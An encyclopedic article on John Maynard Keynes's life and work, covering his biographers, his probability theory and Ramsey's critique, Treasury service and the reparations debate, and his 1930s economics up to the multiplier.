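# John Maynard Keynes: his career as Cambridge economist, Treasury official and negotiator at Bretton Woods

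## The biographies, the years to 1914 and A Treatise on Probability

John Maynard Keynes (1883–1946) was an English economist whose explanation of mass unemployment in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) founded Keynesian economics. Born in Cambridge on 5 June 1883, he went to Eton in 1897 and to King's College, Cambridge, in 1902. He worked as a clerk in the India Office from 1906 to 1908, then returned to Cambridge to lecture in economics and became a fellow of King's in 1909. In January 1915 he joined the Treasury, which sent him to the Paris peace conference of 1919. He resigned that June over the terms for Germany and attacked them in *The Economic Consequences of the Peace*. Between the wars he taught, wrote for newspapers, managed the college's money as bursar of King's and speculated on his own account. He married the Russian ballerina Lydia Lopokova in 1925.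 He returned to the Treasury in 1940 and entered the House of Lords in 1942. In 1944 he led the British delegation to Bretton Woods, the conference that designed the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and in 1945 he negotiated a large American loan to Britain. He died in Sussex on 21 April 1946.

### What the account of his life rests on

Most scholarship on Keynes since the 1970s draws on *The Collected Writings of John Maynard Keynes*, which the Royal Economic Society published in thirty volumes between 1971 and 1989. The edition reprints his books and adds articles, official memoranda, drafts and professional letters. It covers his work as an economist and official very fully, but his private correspondence mostly stayed in the archives, and biographers differ a good deal in how much they use it.

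Roy Harrod had no such edition when he wrote the authorised *Life*, published in 1951. He was an Oxford economist and a friend of Keynes, and he took the job partly because he expected later biographers, who would have known neither Keynes nor his circle, to misread both. He could question people who had witnessed the events he described. But Keynes's mother and many of his friends were still alive, and Harrod left out Keynes's love affairs with men and played down his 1916 application for exemption from conscription. His book is valuable as a witness's account of how Keynes talked and worked, but it is unreliable on the subjects it omits or plays down.

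Two much fuller biographies superseded it. Donald Moggridge, an economist and an editor of the *Collected Writings*, published *Maynard Keynes: An Economist's Biography* in 1992. The historian Robert Skidelsky published his biography in three volumes: *Hopes Betrayed* (1983), *The Economist as Saviour* (1992) and *Fighting for Britain* (2000), the last of which treats the wartime negotiations with Washington as a struggle over British independence. The historian Paul Addison compared Moggridge's book with Skidelsky's second volume in the London Review of Books. Moggridge covers Keynes's whole life in 941 pages, while Skidelsky's second volume devotes 731 to the years 1920 to 1937.

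The two men also had different aims. Moggridge wanted to follow a professional career, using papers he had spent twenty years editing, and he sticks closely to the record. Addison praised his critical discussion of the philosophy and the economics, and was surprised that the book ends without a conclusion. Skidelsky wanted to show how the private man and the public one affected each other, so he quotes Lydia's love letters as well as the evidence to official committees, and adds a lot of general history. He argues that Keynes became a great economist because he could draw on so much from outside economics, including his early work on probability, his experience as a speculator and even the legend of King Midas. He also sees Keynes as a political economist throughout, who "invented theory to justify what he wanted to do."

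Addison clearly preferred Skidelsky, but Addison was a fellow historian and gave Moggridge only a closing paragraph. Moggridge is probably the safer guide to what Keynes wrote, when, and in which committee. Skidelsky is better on why it mattered to Keynes, which means he offers more interpretation for a reader to disagree with. He does criticise Keynes, calling him "spectacularly wrong" to think that economies left to themselves would simply stagnate.

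Most later biographers have looked for a new angle on the same material. Richard Davenport-Hines, in *Universal Man* (2015), organized Keynes's life by his roles, including official, lover and connoisseur, and gave less space to his economic theory. Zachary Carter, in *The Price of Peace* (2020), continued past Keynes's death to cover his followers in the United States. Skidelsky died in April 2026; his last book was *Keynes for Our Times*.

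### Cambridge and the India Office

Keynes grew up in Cambridge, where his father, John Neville Keynes, lectured on logic and economics at the university and his mother, Florence, was a social reformer who later became mayor. His father coached him for the scholarship examinations that took him to Eton, where he did well at nearly everything and best at mathematics. He went up to King's College in October 1902 to take the three-year course in mathematics, sat the final examination in 1905 and came twelfth in the first class. Some accounts date his degree to May 1904, which cannot be right because he had not yet finished the course.

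Philosophy interested Keynes more than mathematics did. In 1903 he joined the Apostles, a semi-secret discussion society, and that autumn G. E. Moore, a philosopher and an older member, published *Principia Ethica*. Moore argued that "good" names a simple quality which people can recognise but cannot define, and that the best things are affection between people and the enjoyment of beauty. He also held that the right action is the one that produces the most good. Since nobody can trace the effects of an action into the distant future, he concluded that people should usually follow the accepted moral rules. In an early paper to the Apostles, Keynes replied that ignorance of remote effects is no argument against an action whose foreseeable effects are good, provided there is no reason to expect the remote ones to be bad. To defend this reply he needed an account of what it is rational to believe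 on incomplete evidence, and he worked on one, with interruptions, for the next fifteen years.

Keynes's only formal training in economics was a single term of Alfred Marshall's lectures, which he attended after his degree. Marshall, the leading British economist of the day, begged him to take up the subject. In 1906 Keynes came second in the civil service examination. The man who came first chose the Treasury, and Keynes went to the India Office in London. The post left him time to write about probability, but by 1908 he was bored.

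He submitted the result to King's as a fellowship dissertation in December 1907, and the college turned it down. Keynes blamed one of the examiners, the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead, but rewrote the dissertation. The following summer, still without a fellowship, he resigned from the India Office to take a Cambridge lectureship in economics that Marshall had arranged and that economists at first paid for out of their own pockets. King's accepted the revised dissertation in 1909, so he won his fellowship for work in philosophy while he was teaching economics.

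His first subject as an economist was India. He published an article on how a world downturn affected India in the *Economic Journal* in 1909, became the journal's editor in 1911, at 28, and published *Indian Currency and Finance* in 1913. The book explains how India kept the rupee steady at fifteen to the pound while people there used silver and paper money instead of gold coins. When buyers of Indian exports wanted rupees, the government sold them bills in London that were payable in rupees in India. When the rupee was weak, the government sold bills in India that were payable in sterling in London, out of a reserve there that linked the rupee to gold.

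Many critics saw this as a stopgap until India could afford a proper gold coinage, but Keynes argued that it was the better system. Gold in people's pockets is expensive to acquire, and the authorities can't use it in a crisis as they can a central reserve. He did criticise how officials ran the system, and he wanted a state bank that could expand the supply of money in the busy season. The government put him on its Royal Commission on Indian finance in the same year. Much of the book patiently describes how the system worked, which may surprise readers who know only the later Keynes, but he was already treating gold as a convention that good management could economise on.

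### Probability as a relation between evidence and conclusion

By the summer of 1914 the dissertation was in proof as a book. The philosopher C. D. Broad (1922), in *Critical Notices*, remembered going over the proofs with Keynes and Bertrand Russell in the long vacation, until Keynes left in a motorcycle sidecar to advise the authorities in London on the foreign exchanges. The book was not published until after the war.

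In *A Treatise on Probability*, Keynes (1921) treated probability as a branch of logic. He held that a statement is probable only relative to some body of evidence, just as a place is distant only relative to another place. He wrote *a/h* for the degree of belief in a conclusion *a* that knowledge of the evidence *h* makes rational. New evidence *h*₁ gives a new probability, *a/hh*₁, without making the old one any less true. People differ in the evidence they have, but what that evidence supports does not depend on them: "A proposition is not probable because we think it so." Keynes thought the relation between evidence and conclusion was indefinable, as Moore had thought goodness was, and held that people must simply see it, as they see that a conclusion follows from its premises.

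He then denied that all such relations have numerical values. Insurers will put a price on almost anything, but Keynes argued that their prices need not measure anyone's reasoned estimate of the chances. His example was the rates at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, for the American presidential election of 1912: 60 per cent to insure against a victory by Wilson, 30 against Taft and 20 against Roosevelt. These add up to 110, so a broker who sold equal amounts of all three would make 10 per cent whoever won.

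Keynes went on to argue that some probabilities cannot even be ranked. Suppose someone is setting out for a walk when the barometer is high and the clouds are black. Let *a* be "it will rain" and *h* what the walker knew before looking at either. The high barometer (*b*) alone makes rain less likely, so *a/hb* is less than *a/h*. The black clouds (*c*) alone make it more likely, so *a/hc* is greater than *a/h*. A single new fact always allows such a comparison. But the walker has both facts, and there may be no common scale for weighing one against the other. If there is none, *a/hbc* is neither greater than *a/h*, nor less, nor equal to it. Nor can the walker say whether rain is more likely than not, less likely than not, or exactly as likely as not. Keynes advised deciding by caprice whether to take an umbrella, and wasting no time on the question.

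Keynes argued against simply calling the chance one half in such a case. The rule behind that answer, which he named the principle of indifference, gives equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no known reason to prefer any of them. Used carelessly, it produces contradictions. If nothing is known about a book's colour, "red" and "not red" each get a probability of one half, but so do "black" and "not black", and "blue" and "not blue". Three incompatible colours then each have a probability of one half. Quantities raise a similar problem. If the volume of a unit mass of some substance lies between 1 and 3, the rule makes a volume between 1 and 2 as likely as one between 2 and 3. But if the rule is applied to the density, which is one divided by the volume, it makes a volume between 1 and 1½ as likely as one between 1½ and 3. The two answers agree only if the volume has no chance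 of lying between 1½ and 2.

Keynes kept the principle of indifference but put two conditions on it. The relevant evidence must bear on each alternative in the same way, which is a matter of judgement rather than formula. And neither alternative may split into further possibilities of its own kind, as "not red" splits into black, blue and the rest. Problems about dice and well-described urns meet these conditions, but a great many everyday questions do not, and the principle cannot give numerical probabilities for those.

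In a further chapter, Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the amount of evidence for it, which he called the weight of the argument. Suppose one urn is known to hold black and white balls in equal numbers, while in another the proportion is unknown and each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing white is one half for both, but the judgment about the first urn rests on more knowledge. New relevant evidence may raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes admitted that he could not say how much weight mattered in practice, or when a person should stop collecting evidence and act. He returned to the idea in 1936 when he wrote about the confidence of investors.

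Broad thought the book was the best available on the logical foundations of probability. Statisticians have been less impressed. Robert (2010), in *Reading Keynes' Treatise on Probability*, found no statistical advance in the book and complained that Keynes ignored the testing methods that Karl Pearson and William Gosset had already begun to develop. This seems a fair verdict on the final part of the book, which deals with statistical inference. But Robert deliberately set aside the philosophical chapters, which drew the most damaging criticism.

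### Ramsey's objection and Keynes's reply

The criticism came from Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher whom Keynes admired and who was twenty years younger. Ramsey first attacked the *Treatise* in 1922, when he was still a student, and gave his full case in "Truth and Probability", part of which he read to a Cambridge philosophy club in 1926. His main objection was that he did not perceive the logical relations of probability that Keynes said people perceive, and he suspected that nobody else did either. If people could perceive them, he argued, they ought to agree most readily about the simplest cases, yet no one can say with any confidence what probability "this is red" gives to "that is red". When Ramsey considered how strongly some evidence supported a conclusion, he found himself asking how strongly he would believe the conclusion if that evidence were all he had.

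So he started from belief, and measured a person's degree of belief by the odds at which they would bet. Someone who would pay up to 60 pence for a ticket worth a pound if it rains believes in rain to degree 0.6. Logic requires these degrees to be consistent with one another. Anyone who held the Lloyd's figures that Keynes had used, 60, 30 and 20 per cent, as real degrees of belief in the three candidates would pay 110 pence for a set of tickets that could never return more than 100. People whose beliefs obey the rules of probability would not accept bets that guarantee a loss.

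Keynes and Ramsey would disagree about what a number means for a walker who is unsure whether it will rain. Ramsey's method produces a number by having the walker name a price for a bet on rain. Keynes had already argued that such a price may be arbitrary, and that being willing to quote it does not show that the evidence supports it. Ramsey could accept this, because he was measuring the walker's belief and had given up on the relation that was supposed to justify it. He still had to explain why one consistent set of beliefs is more reasonable than another. His answer was that good habits of inference are the ones that tend to lead to true opinions.

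Ramsey died in January 1930, aged 26, and "Truth and Probability" appeared in full the following year. Keynes reviewed the volume and accepted that the calculus of probability is a set of rules for keeping degrees of belief consistent, and that the beliefs themselves come from our human makeup, much as perception and memory do, rather than from formal logic. "So far I yield to Ramsey—I think he is right," he wrote. But he did not think that calling induction a useful mental habit fully explained it. *Keynes on Ramsey on Probability* (2014) points out that it is far from clear how much Keynes conceded.

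Scholars have argued since the 1980s over how far Ramsey changed Keynes's view of probability, and Gerrard (2023) sets out the positions in *Keynes, Ramsey, and Pragmatism*. Anna Carabelli and Rod O'Donnell hold that Keynes kept the essentials of his logical theory. Bradley Bateman holds that he adopted Ramsey's, and cites the use of mathematical expectation (returns weighted by their probabilities) in *The General Theory*. Jochen Runde takes a middle position, arguing that Keynes gave up the objective relations but still believed that only some probabilities can be measured. Gerrard thinks that Ramsey's general outlook, which judged ideas by their use in guiding action, changed Keynes more than even Bateman allows, but that Keynes never adopted measured subjective probabilities. Bateman (2023) has replied on the narrower question of mathematical expectation.

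Carabelli and O'Donnell's reading is hard to reconcile with a sentence in which Keynes says that Ramsey is right. Bateman's reading is weakened by the fact, which he concedes, that Keynes never mentioned the betting method. Keynes had spent a chapter arguing that some probabilities have no number, and he would surely have said so if he had changed his mind. Runde's reading fits Keynes's words on the subject better than either, though Keynes left very few and wrote them in a review of a dead friend's book.

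## The wartime Treasury and The Economic Consequences of the Peace

Within about two years of joining the Treasury, Keynes was running the division that managed Britain's external finance. Britain was lending heavily to Russia, Italy and France, and all four countries were buying food, metals and munitions in the United States. The Treasury could raise pounds at home by taxing and borrowing, but American suppliers wanted dollars, which had to come from exports, gold, sales of British-owned American securities, or loans in New York. Keynes and his colleagues rationed the dollars, partly by tying loans to purchases that London had approved.

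This work set him against David Lloyd George, who as minister of munitions in 1915 wanted a bigger army and more shells. Reginald McKenna, the chancellor, replied that Britain could borrow in America only while Wall Street believed it would pay every bill on time. He and his officials thought the country could barely keep going until the end of March 1916. Lloyd George derided this. *We can conquer unemployment* (Clarke, 2012) quotes his later complaint that Keynes was "more alarming and much more jargonish" than the head of the Treasury.

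March 1916 passed without a collapse, so Lloyd George had some excuse for his mockery. But that October Keynes calculated that Britain had to raise in North America about £2 million of the £5 million it spent on the war each day, and McKenna warned ministers that the American president would soon be able to dictate terms. Britain's credit had nearly run out when the United States entered the war in April 1917 and began lending to the Allies directly. According to *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* (Keynes, 1919), Britain ended the war having lent £1,740 million to its allies and borrowed £842 million from the United States. Russia owed £568 million of the money Britain had lent, and its new government had repudiated its debts.

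### The exemption application

Parliament introduced conscription for single men in January 1916. Harrod portrayed Keynes's announcement that he would object to compulsory service as a gesture for his Bloomsbury friends. In Harrod's account, Keynes then answered his call-up on Treasury notepaper, saying he was too busy to attend.

*First World War* (King's College, Cambridge, 2014) summarises a fuller account published in 1960 by Elizabeth Johnson, an editor of the *Collected Writings*. On 28 February Keynes wrote a statement for the local tribunal, claiming exemption because he had a conscientious objection to conscription. The Treasury gave him six months' exemption from 2 March because of his work, but he did not withdraw his claim. On 27 March he wrote to the tribunal on Treasury notepaper that he was too busy to come, and two days later it turned down his claim because he was already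 exempt.

Clive Bell, who shared a house with Keynes during the war, said that he was no pacifist and objected only to being made to fight. Skidelsky and Moggridge, who both had Johnson's evidence, take the objection seriously. Skidelsky connects it with Keynes's thoughts of resigning. This seems the most likely explanation, since Keynes already had a Treasury exemption and needed a second one only if he might leave the Treasury. He stayed but was unhappy, and late in 1917 he wrote, "I work for a government I despise for ends I think criminal," in a letter that Schuker (2014) quotes in *J.M. Keynes and the Personal Politics of Reparations*.

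### Reparations at the peace conference

Before the fighting stopped, Keynes was estimating what Germany could pay. *Keynes and Australia* (2000) traces his estimates through the Treasury papers. In October 1918 he thought the Allies could get £1,000 million "without crushing Germany". A Treasury memorandum of 26 November, which he wrote at least in part, put the limit between £2,000 million and £3,000 million, nearer the lower figure.

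On the same day the Imperial War Cabinet set up a rival committee under William Hughes, the Australian prime minister. Keynes gave evidence to it, warning that Germany would have to earn the foreign money by competing fiercely in every export market. The committee reported on 10 December that Germany could pay the whole cost of the war, £24,000 million, at £1,200 million a year. The next day Lloyd George, now prime minister and with a general election due on 14 December, told a Bristol audience that he would demand it. He then sent Hughes to Paris to negotiate reparations, along with Lord Cunliffe, a former governor of the Bank of England, and Lord Sumner, a judge. Keynes was the chief Treasury representative at the conference, but the Treasury had no seat on the reparations committee. Schuker notes that Keynes got much of his information on reparations second-hand from American officials,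 which is not apparent from his book.

The Americans held that the Armistice ruled out charging Germany for the general cost of the war. Hughes tried to get round this by arguing that the taxes people paid for the war were damage to civilians. President Wilson rejected this argument, but he gave way on war pensions and on the allowances governments had paid to soldiers' families. The South African general Jan Smuts supplied the argument that a discharged soldier is a civilian again.

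The British delegates wanted pensions in the reparations bill because they expected them to raise the Empire's share of whatever Germany paid. Keynes's own estimates imply that pensions raised Britain's share only slightly, from 27 per cent to about 28. But he thought the French had hugely exaggerated the damage to their country. If the French finance minister's figure for damage is used instead, pensions roughly double the British share, from about 8 per cent to 17.

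Soon after the Armistice, Keynes also proposed cancelling all the debts that the Allies owed one another. He told his superiors that what Britain was owed was partly "paper claims", while its debt to America was very real. In the spring of 1919 he proposed a less direct plan, in which Germany would issue bonds guaranteed by the Allies and America, use some of them to buy food and raw materials, and hand over the rest as reparations. The Allies could then use these bonds to settle their own debts. The American Treasury refused, and American bankers offered private credits instead. Wilson objected that the Allies were stripping Germany of its working capital and then asking Americans to replace it. His objection was reasonable, but his own government had no other plan for reviving Europe.

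In the last weeks of the peace conference, Lloyd George asked Keynes for a milder alternative to a British plan that would have required Germany to pay up to £600 million a year until 1961, but nothing came of it. Keynes resigned in early June and wrote *The Economic Consequences of the Peace* over the summer.

### The argument of the book

Keynes began with the terms Germany had agreed to when it laid down its arms, which required it to compensate the Allies for "all damage done to the civilian population" and to civilian property. He took this to cover ruined houses, stolen machinery and sunken merchant ships, but not the cost of armies. For Britain he counted 7.76 million tons of lost shipping at £30 a ton, added £40 a ton for cargoes and £30 million for air raids and everything else, and got £570 million. With £800 million for France, £500 million for Belgium and £250 million for the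 other Allies, the total came to £2,120 million. He admitted that much of this was guesswork and gave a range of £1,600 million to £3,000 million.

Next he worked out what the Allies were claiming under the treaty. The treaty set no total, because any figure that Germany could pay would have disappointed voters in Britain and France. A Reparation Commission had until May 1921 to fix the sum. Keynes took the top of his range, £3,000 million, and added £5,000 million for pensions and allowances, for a total of £8,000 million. Unpaid debt would grow at 5 per cent interest. He calculated that if Germany paid £150 million a year until 1936, it would by then owe £13,000 million.

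The third step was Germany's capacity to pay, and Keynes had to explain why a country cannot pay foreigners simply by taxing itself. Suppose the German government collects a billion marks and gives them to France. A French builder has no use for marks, so the French government can only spend them on German goods or sell them to someone who wants German goods. Either way, Germany has to export something. But Germany also needs foreign money to import food and cotton. Unless foreigners lend to it, or it has income from investments and shipping abroad, it can pay only what it earns from exports beyond the cost of its imports.

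Germany had no trade surplus before the war. In 1913 its imports were £538 million and its exports £505 million, and over five years the average gap was £74 million. Income from foreign investments and shipping had covered the gap, but the treaty took away most of both. Keynes reviewed the main exports and noted that Germany was losing three-quarters of its iron ore and nearly a third of its coal, and that it could not sell more cotton or woollen cloth without importing more cotton and wool.

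He then guessed as high as he could "without being foolish". Germany might improve its trade balance by £100 million a year at pre-war prices. Closing the old trade deficit of £74 million would leave only £26 million of that, but Keynes allowed £50 million. He then doubled this to £100 million a year because prices had roughly doubled since 1913.

To turn £100 million a year into a lump sum, Keynes assumed that Germany would pay 5 per cent interest on the debt and 1 per cent towards repaying it. The payments would then support a debt of £1,667 million (£100 million ÷ 0.06), which he rounded to £1,700 million. As the debt shrank, less of each payment would go on interest and more on repayment, so Germany would clear it in about 37 years. Extending the payments would add little, since even £100 million a year for ever is worth only £2,000 million at 5 per cent. Keynes added something for ships,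 securities and ceded property, and arrived at £2,000 million as "a safe maximum figure".

Keynes rejected the argument that Germany could pay far more because before the war it had saved over £400 million a year and spent up to £100 million on arms. He replied that a poorer Germany would save much less. In any case, workers who build houses or railways at home do not earn foreign money, and moving them into export trades takes time and capital. He accepted that Germany could later pay substantially more in some circumstances, such as if the Allies supported its industry for five or ten years with large loans and open markets.

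Keynes proposed terms much gentler than the maximum he thought Germany could pay. He suggested a total of £2,000 million, with £500 million credited for property already surrendered and the rest payable in thirty instalments of £50 million without interest. Discounted at 5 per cent, those instalments were worth less than £800 million. He also wanted the Allies to cancel their debts to one another. He called reducing Germany to servitude for a generation "abhorrent and detestable", even if it were possible.

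### The London Schedule

In April 1921 the Reparation Commission set the debt at 132 billion gold marks, or about £6,500 million, at the bottom of the range Keynes had predicted. In May the London Schedule of Payments divided the debt into three sets of bonds. *The reparation problem, 1918-1924* gives them as 12 billion marks of A bonds, 38 billion of B bonds and 82 billion of C bonds. The commission would issue the C bonds only when it was satisfied that Germany was paying enough to service them, and until then they carried no interest.

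The size of the annual payments shows that no one expected much from the C bonds. Germany was to pay 2 billion marks a year plus 26 per cent of the value of its exports, which *Allied Reparations Policy, 1918-1923* puts at roughly another billion. The A and B bonds together came to 50 billion marks, and at 5 per cent interest and 1 per cent repayment they needed 3 billion a year, which left nothing for the 82 billion in C bonds. The C bonds let Allied politicians announce a large total without having to collect it. The historian Sally Marks, quoted in the University of Oregon's *The Burden of Reparations*, calls them "chimerical".

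| | £ million |
|---|---|
| Hughes committee, December 1918 | 24,000 |
| Keynes's estimate of the claim under the treaty | 8,000 |
| London Schedule, full total | about 6,500 |
| London Schedule, A and B bonds only | about 2,450 |
| Keynes's estimate of the claim under the Armistice terms | 2,120 |
| Keynes's ceiling for what Germany could pay | 2,000 |
| What Germany paid by 1932, in cash and kind | about 1,000 |

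The effective demand was therefore only about a fifth above Keynes's ceiling, although the yearly payment, about 7 per cent of German national product, was nearly 50 per cent more than his figure of £100 million. The compound interest that had alarmed him most never applied to the C bonds. His argument about incentives was stronger, because while the C bonds existed, a German government that put its finances in order risked a larger bill.

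### Sales and political effect

The book came out in December 1919. By Skidelsky's count it had sold more than 100,000 copies by the following summer, most of them in the United States, and publishers were bringing out translations in eleven languages. Many readers were drawn by the portraits of the statesmen at Paris, above all that of Wilson as a slow-witted preacher whom the Europeans had outmanoeuvred. The Marshall Library's *Economic Consequences of the Peace* records that André Tardieu, one of the French negotiators, replied in an American magazine with what Keynes called "personal abuse".

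Some critics blamed Keynes for the American refusal to ratify the treaty. He can't have caused the Senate's first vote against it, in November 1919, because that was before his book was published. Opponents did use the book before the second vote in March 1920. His influence lasted longer in Britain, where he gave educated readers economic reasons for thinking the treaty unjust. Many of them still thought so when Hitler began to break it.

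### Mantoux's criticism and the replies

The French economist Étienne Mantoux wrote his reply to Keynes, *The Carthaginian Peace*, in America during the Second World War and was killed on active service in Bavaria in April 1945. Mantoux (1946) compared Keynes's forecasts with what had happened. Keynes had expected German iron and steel to decline, but by 1927 steel output was about 30 per cent above the 1913 level for the same territory. He had expected Germany to save less than £100 million (about 2 billion marks) a year, but in 1925 it saved an estimated 6.4 billion marks. He had doubted that Germany could pay 2 billion marks a year, but under Hitler it spent about seven times as much on rearmament. Mantoux added that after 1940 Germany had extracted huge sums from the countries it occupied without currency difficulties.

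Mantoux was plainly right about production. Keynes had a partial defence, because he had made an exception for foreign loans and American loans rebuilt much of German industry after 1924, but he had not expected anyone to lend the money.

The comparison with rearmament is weaker. Hitler's government paid German workers in marks to make weapons for Germany, and did not have to sell the weapons abroad. The spending shows that Germany was not simply too poor, since a determined government could take a very large sum from its citizens, but not that foreigners would have bought that much more from Germany. Germany could take goods from the occupied countries because its army was there.

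Economists have suggested ways round the difficulty. Equitable Growth's *Refereeing Mantoux-Keynes on the Treaty of Versailles* criticizes Mantoux but accepts that Germany could have paid by taxing its citizens, buying shares in German companies and giving the shares to the French to sell. That would have required foreign buyers willing to invest in Germany. The Swedish economist Bertil Ohlin made a more general objection to Keynes in 1929. A reparations payment makes Germans poorer and the recipients richer, so Germans buy fewer imports and the recipients spend more, some of it on German goods. Part of the export surplus therefore appears without a fall in German prices. Keynes had given this effect too little attention, though it would have helped only if the Allies let the goods in.

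Germany paid reparations largely with borrowed money. *The German Transfer Problem, 1920-1933* traces the borrowing to the Dawes Plan of 1924, which gave private lenders priority over reparations in access to foreign currency. The Young Plan of 1929 reversed the order, and the lending stopped. On this account, reparations contributed to the German slump through the rules about which creditors came first, a danger Keynes had not discussed in 1919.

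Historians have also become kinder to the treaty. A 2018 New Statesman article stresses the French case: Germany had invaded France and wrecked its industrial north, and France had lost a higher proportion of its men of military age than any country except Serbia. *Keynes's Economic Consequences of the Peace after 100 Years*, edited by Clavin, Corsetti and colleagues, is more favourable to Keynes. The publisher's summary calls his predictions "all too accurate", which is fair to his fears for European politics but too generous to his forecasts for German industry.

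Schuker makes the most personal charge, which concerns Keynes's relationship with the German banker Carl Melchior. They met in January 1919, during talks about food supplies, and Keynes later told friends that he had been "in a sort of way" in love with Melchior. Schuker uses German archives to show that the two worked together against reparations for years, and that Keynes helped draft a German reparations note in 1923. Their collaboration is good reason to read Keynes's journalism of the 1920s as the work of a participant, but their relationship does not explain the figure of £2,000 million, which the Treasury had reached in November 1918, before they met.

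## Unemployment: the 1930 essay and The General Theory

From 1921 to 1929 roughly one in ten insured British workers, and often more, had no job. In April 1925 Winston Churchill, then chancellor, put sterling back on gold at its pre-war value, which Keynes thought about 10 per cent too high. He argued in *The Economic Consequences of Mr Churchill* that exporters could compete at that rate only if wages fell, and that the Bank of England could force wages down only by restricting credit until enough people were out of work. The Bank could not cut interest rates to reduce unemployment, because investors would then move their money abroad and drain its gold reserve. So in *Can Lloyd George Do It?*, a pamphlet he wrote with Hubert Henderson for the 1929 election, Keynes backed the Liberal plan to borrow for public works. He advised the Americans to lower interest rates instead, as Patinkin (1987)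 points out in *Keynes, John Maynard*, because they were in much less danger of losing gold.

### The 1930 essay

The editors of the *Collected Writings* trace Keynes's *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) to talks he gave in 1928 to small societies, including ones at Winchester College and Cambridge. The central idea therefore predates the slump. An Anglo-Spanish society then invited him to Madrid. *Keynes in Madrid and the delightful people* (Sellarès, 2020) describes how he asked the British ambassador whether a "fanciful" paper would suit the audience better than a technical one. The ambassador said it would, and Keynes gave the lecture on 10 June 1930. The *Nation and Athenaeum* printed it in two parts on 11 and 18 October, and Keynes included it in *Essays in Persuasion* the following year.

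In February and March 1930, Keynes gave private evidence to the Macmillan Committee, an official inquiry into finance and industry on which he also served. He sat on the government's new Economic Advisory Council, and in October he published *A Treatise on Money* in two volumes.

The argument of *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* starts from the claim that living standards hardly changed between 2000 BC and about 1700. Then inventions came faster, and capital began to grow at compound interest. As an illustration, Keynes took the £40,000 that Queen Elizabeth had invested from Francis Drake's Spanish plunder of 1580, and said that at 3¼ per cent it would have grown to the £4,000 million that Britain now held abroad. (It comes to about £2,900 million, though a rate only a tenth of a point higher closes the gap.)

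Keynes supposed that capital might go on growing by 2 per cent a year, and thought it safe to say that technical efficiency was rising by more than 1 per cent. He predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be between four and eight times as high in a hundred years. A fourfold rise over that period requires growth of about 1.4 per cent a year, and an eightfold rise about 2.1 per cent. The forecast therefore required only modest growth without long interruptions, although it sounded extravagant during a slump.

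He defined technological unemployment as unemployment that arises because people find ways of saving labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought that within his readers' lifetimes, farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the effort they then took. He called this unemployment "a temporary phase of maladjustment", but he did not explain how displaced workers would find new jobs or how long that would take.

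He then asked what people would do with the wealth. He distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, from relative needs, which come from the wish to be superior. Relative needs may have no limit, but Keynes expected people to satisfy the absolute ones and turn to "non-economic purposes", so that the economic problem might be solved, or nearly so, within a century. He worried about how they would cope with leisure. He thought most would still need some work to be content, and that a fifteen-hour week would share out what remained.

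Keynes guessed that fifteen hours of work a week would keep people contented; he did not calculate the number from his growth figures. If incomes rose eightfold while the week fell from about 48 hours to 15, output per hour would have to rise about 26 times, or 3.3 per cent a year. In the 2023 conference paper *Keynes in transition*, Jespersen suggests that Keynes meant to split the gains between more goods and less work, which is easier to believe. Jespersen also thinks Keynes was largely right about growth but wrong that people would feel they had enough.

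Keynes made all this conditional on there being no important wars and no important increase in population. The speed of progress would also depend on leaving scientific matters to science and on how far production exceeded consumption. For at least another century, people would have to keep honouring avarice because it encouraged them to accumulate capital. One passage links the love of compound interest to Jews, an example of the casual antisemitism common in Keynes's circle.

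Sellarès lists Skidelsky among the scholars who treat the essay as a statement of Keynes's ideal society. Sellarès also connects the essay's "delightful people", who enjoy things directly, with the philosophy of G. E. Moore. Skidelsky returned to the essay in *How Much Is Enough?* (2012), which he wrote with his son Edward.

People now often quote the essay in arguments about artificial intelligence and work. *Keynes*, Clark's October 2026 review in Prospect of a play about Keynes, describes a video essay in which the economist Markus Brunnermeier used AI to imitate Keynes and asked the imitation what AI would do to the economy. It answered that the outcome depended on whether governments made sure the gains were shared, a question Keynes hardly discussed in the 1930 essay.

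### A Treatise on Money

Keynes blamed the slump on technological unemployment, the cause Jespersen gives, but in the essay's second paragraph he also blamed the banking system for keeping interest rates too high. *A Treatise on Money* explains why he thought this mattered.

Keynes wanted to explain booms and slumps by the gap between prices and costs. He defined income as what people earn from production, including a normal return on capital but leaving out exceptional profits and losses. On that definition saving and investment can differ, and the difference between them is profit. With prices measured against a base year, his equation for the general price level was

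price level = cost per unit + (investment − saving) ÷ output.

Suppose businesses pay out £80 million to make consumer goods and £20 million to make investment goods, and the investment goods sell at cost. If the public spends £80 million of its £100 million income and saves £20 million, businesses break even. If it saves £30 million instead, it spends only £70 million on consumer goods that cost £80 million to make. Businesses lose £10 million, the amount by which saving exceeds investment, and start to cut wages or jobs. The central bank could stop this by lowering the interest rate to what the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell had called the natural rate, at which investment matches saving.

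Keynes told a similar story about a community that grows only bananas and begins a campaign for thrift. He thought its producers would keep losing money until production stopped and everyone starved, unless the campaign ended or investment rose. This was a weakness in the theory, since real slumps do not end in starvation. Critics also objected that his equations were true by definition, and that he had explained why output rises or falls but not where it settles. Some of the most useful criticism came from the Circus, a group of young Cambridge economists that included Richard Kahn and Joan Robinson.

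### Effective demand and the multiplier

In *The General Theory*, Keynes answered that falling income halts the slump. Suppose that in the example above people save 50 pence less for each pound of income they lose. When income has fallen from £100 million to £80 million, saving has fallen from £30 million to £20 million and again equals investment. Businesses then have no reason to cut output further or to raise it, so the people who lost their jobs stay unemployed. Patinkin considers this the most original idea in the book.

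In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money*, Keynes based the argument on employers' expectations. For any number of workers, there is a minimum sales revenue that would make employing them worthwhile, and a revenue that employers expect to receive. Employers hire more people as long as the expected revenue exceeds the minimum, and stop when the two are equal. Keynes called the expected revenue at that point effective demand. Economists who believed that "supply creates its own demand" assumed that the two amounts were equal at every level of employment, which implied that competition would bring the economy to full employment.

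Keynes replied that people spend only part of any extra income. If new workers produce £100 worth of goods, people receive £100 in income but may spend only £80 of it on consumption. Unless businesses or the government buy the other £20 worth as investment, employers make a loss and lay the workers off again. He called the relation between income and consumption the propensity to consume.

The multiplier follows from the same assumption. Let *c* be the share of each extra pound that people spend. Extra income is the extra investment plus the extra consumption, which is *c* times the extra income, so

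extra income = extra investment × 1/(1 − *c*).

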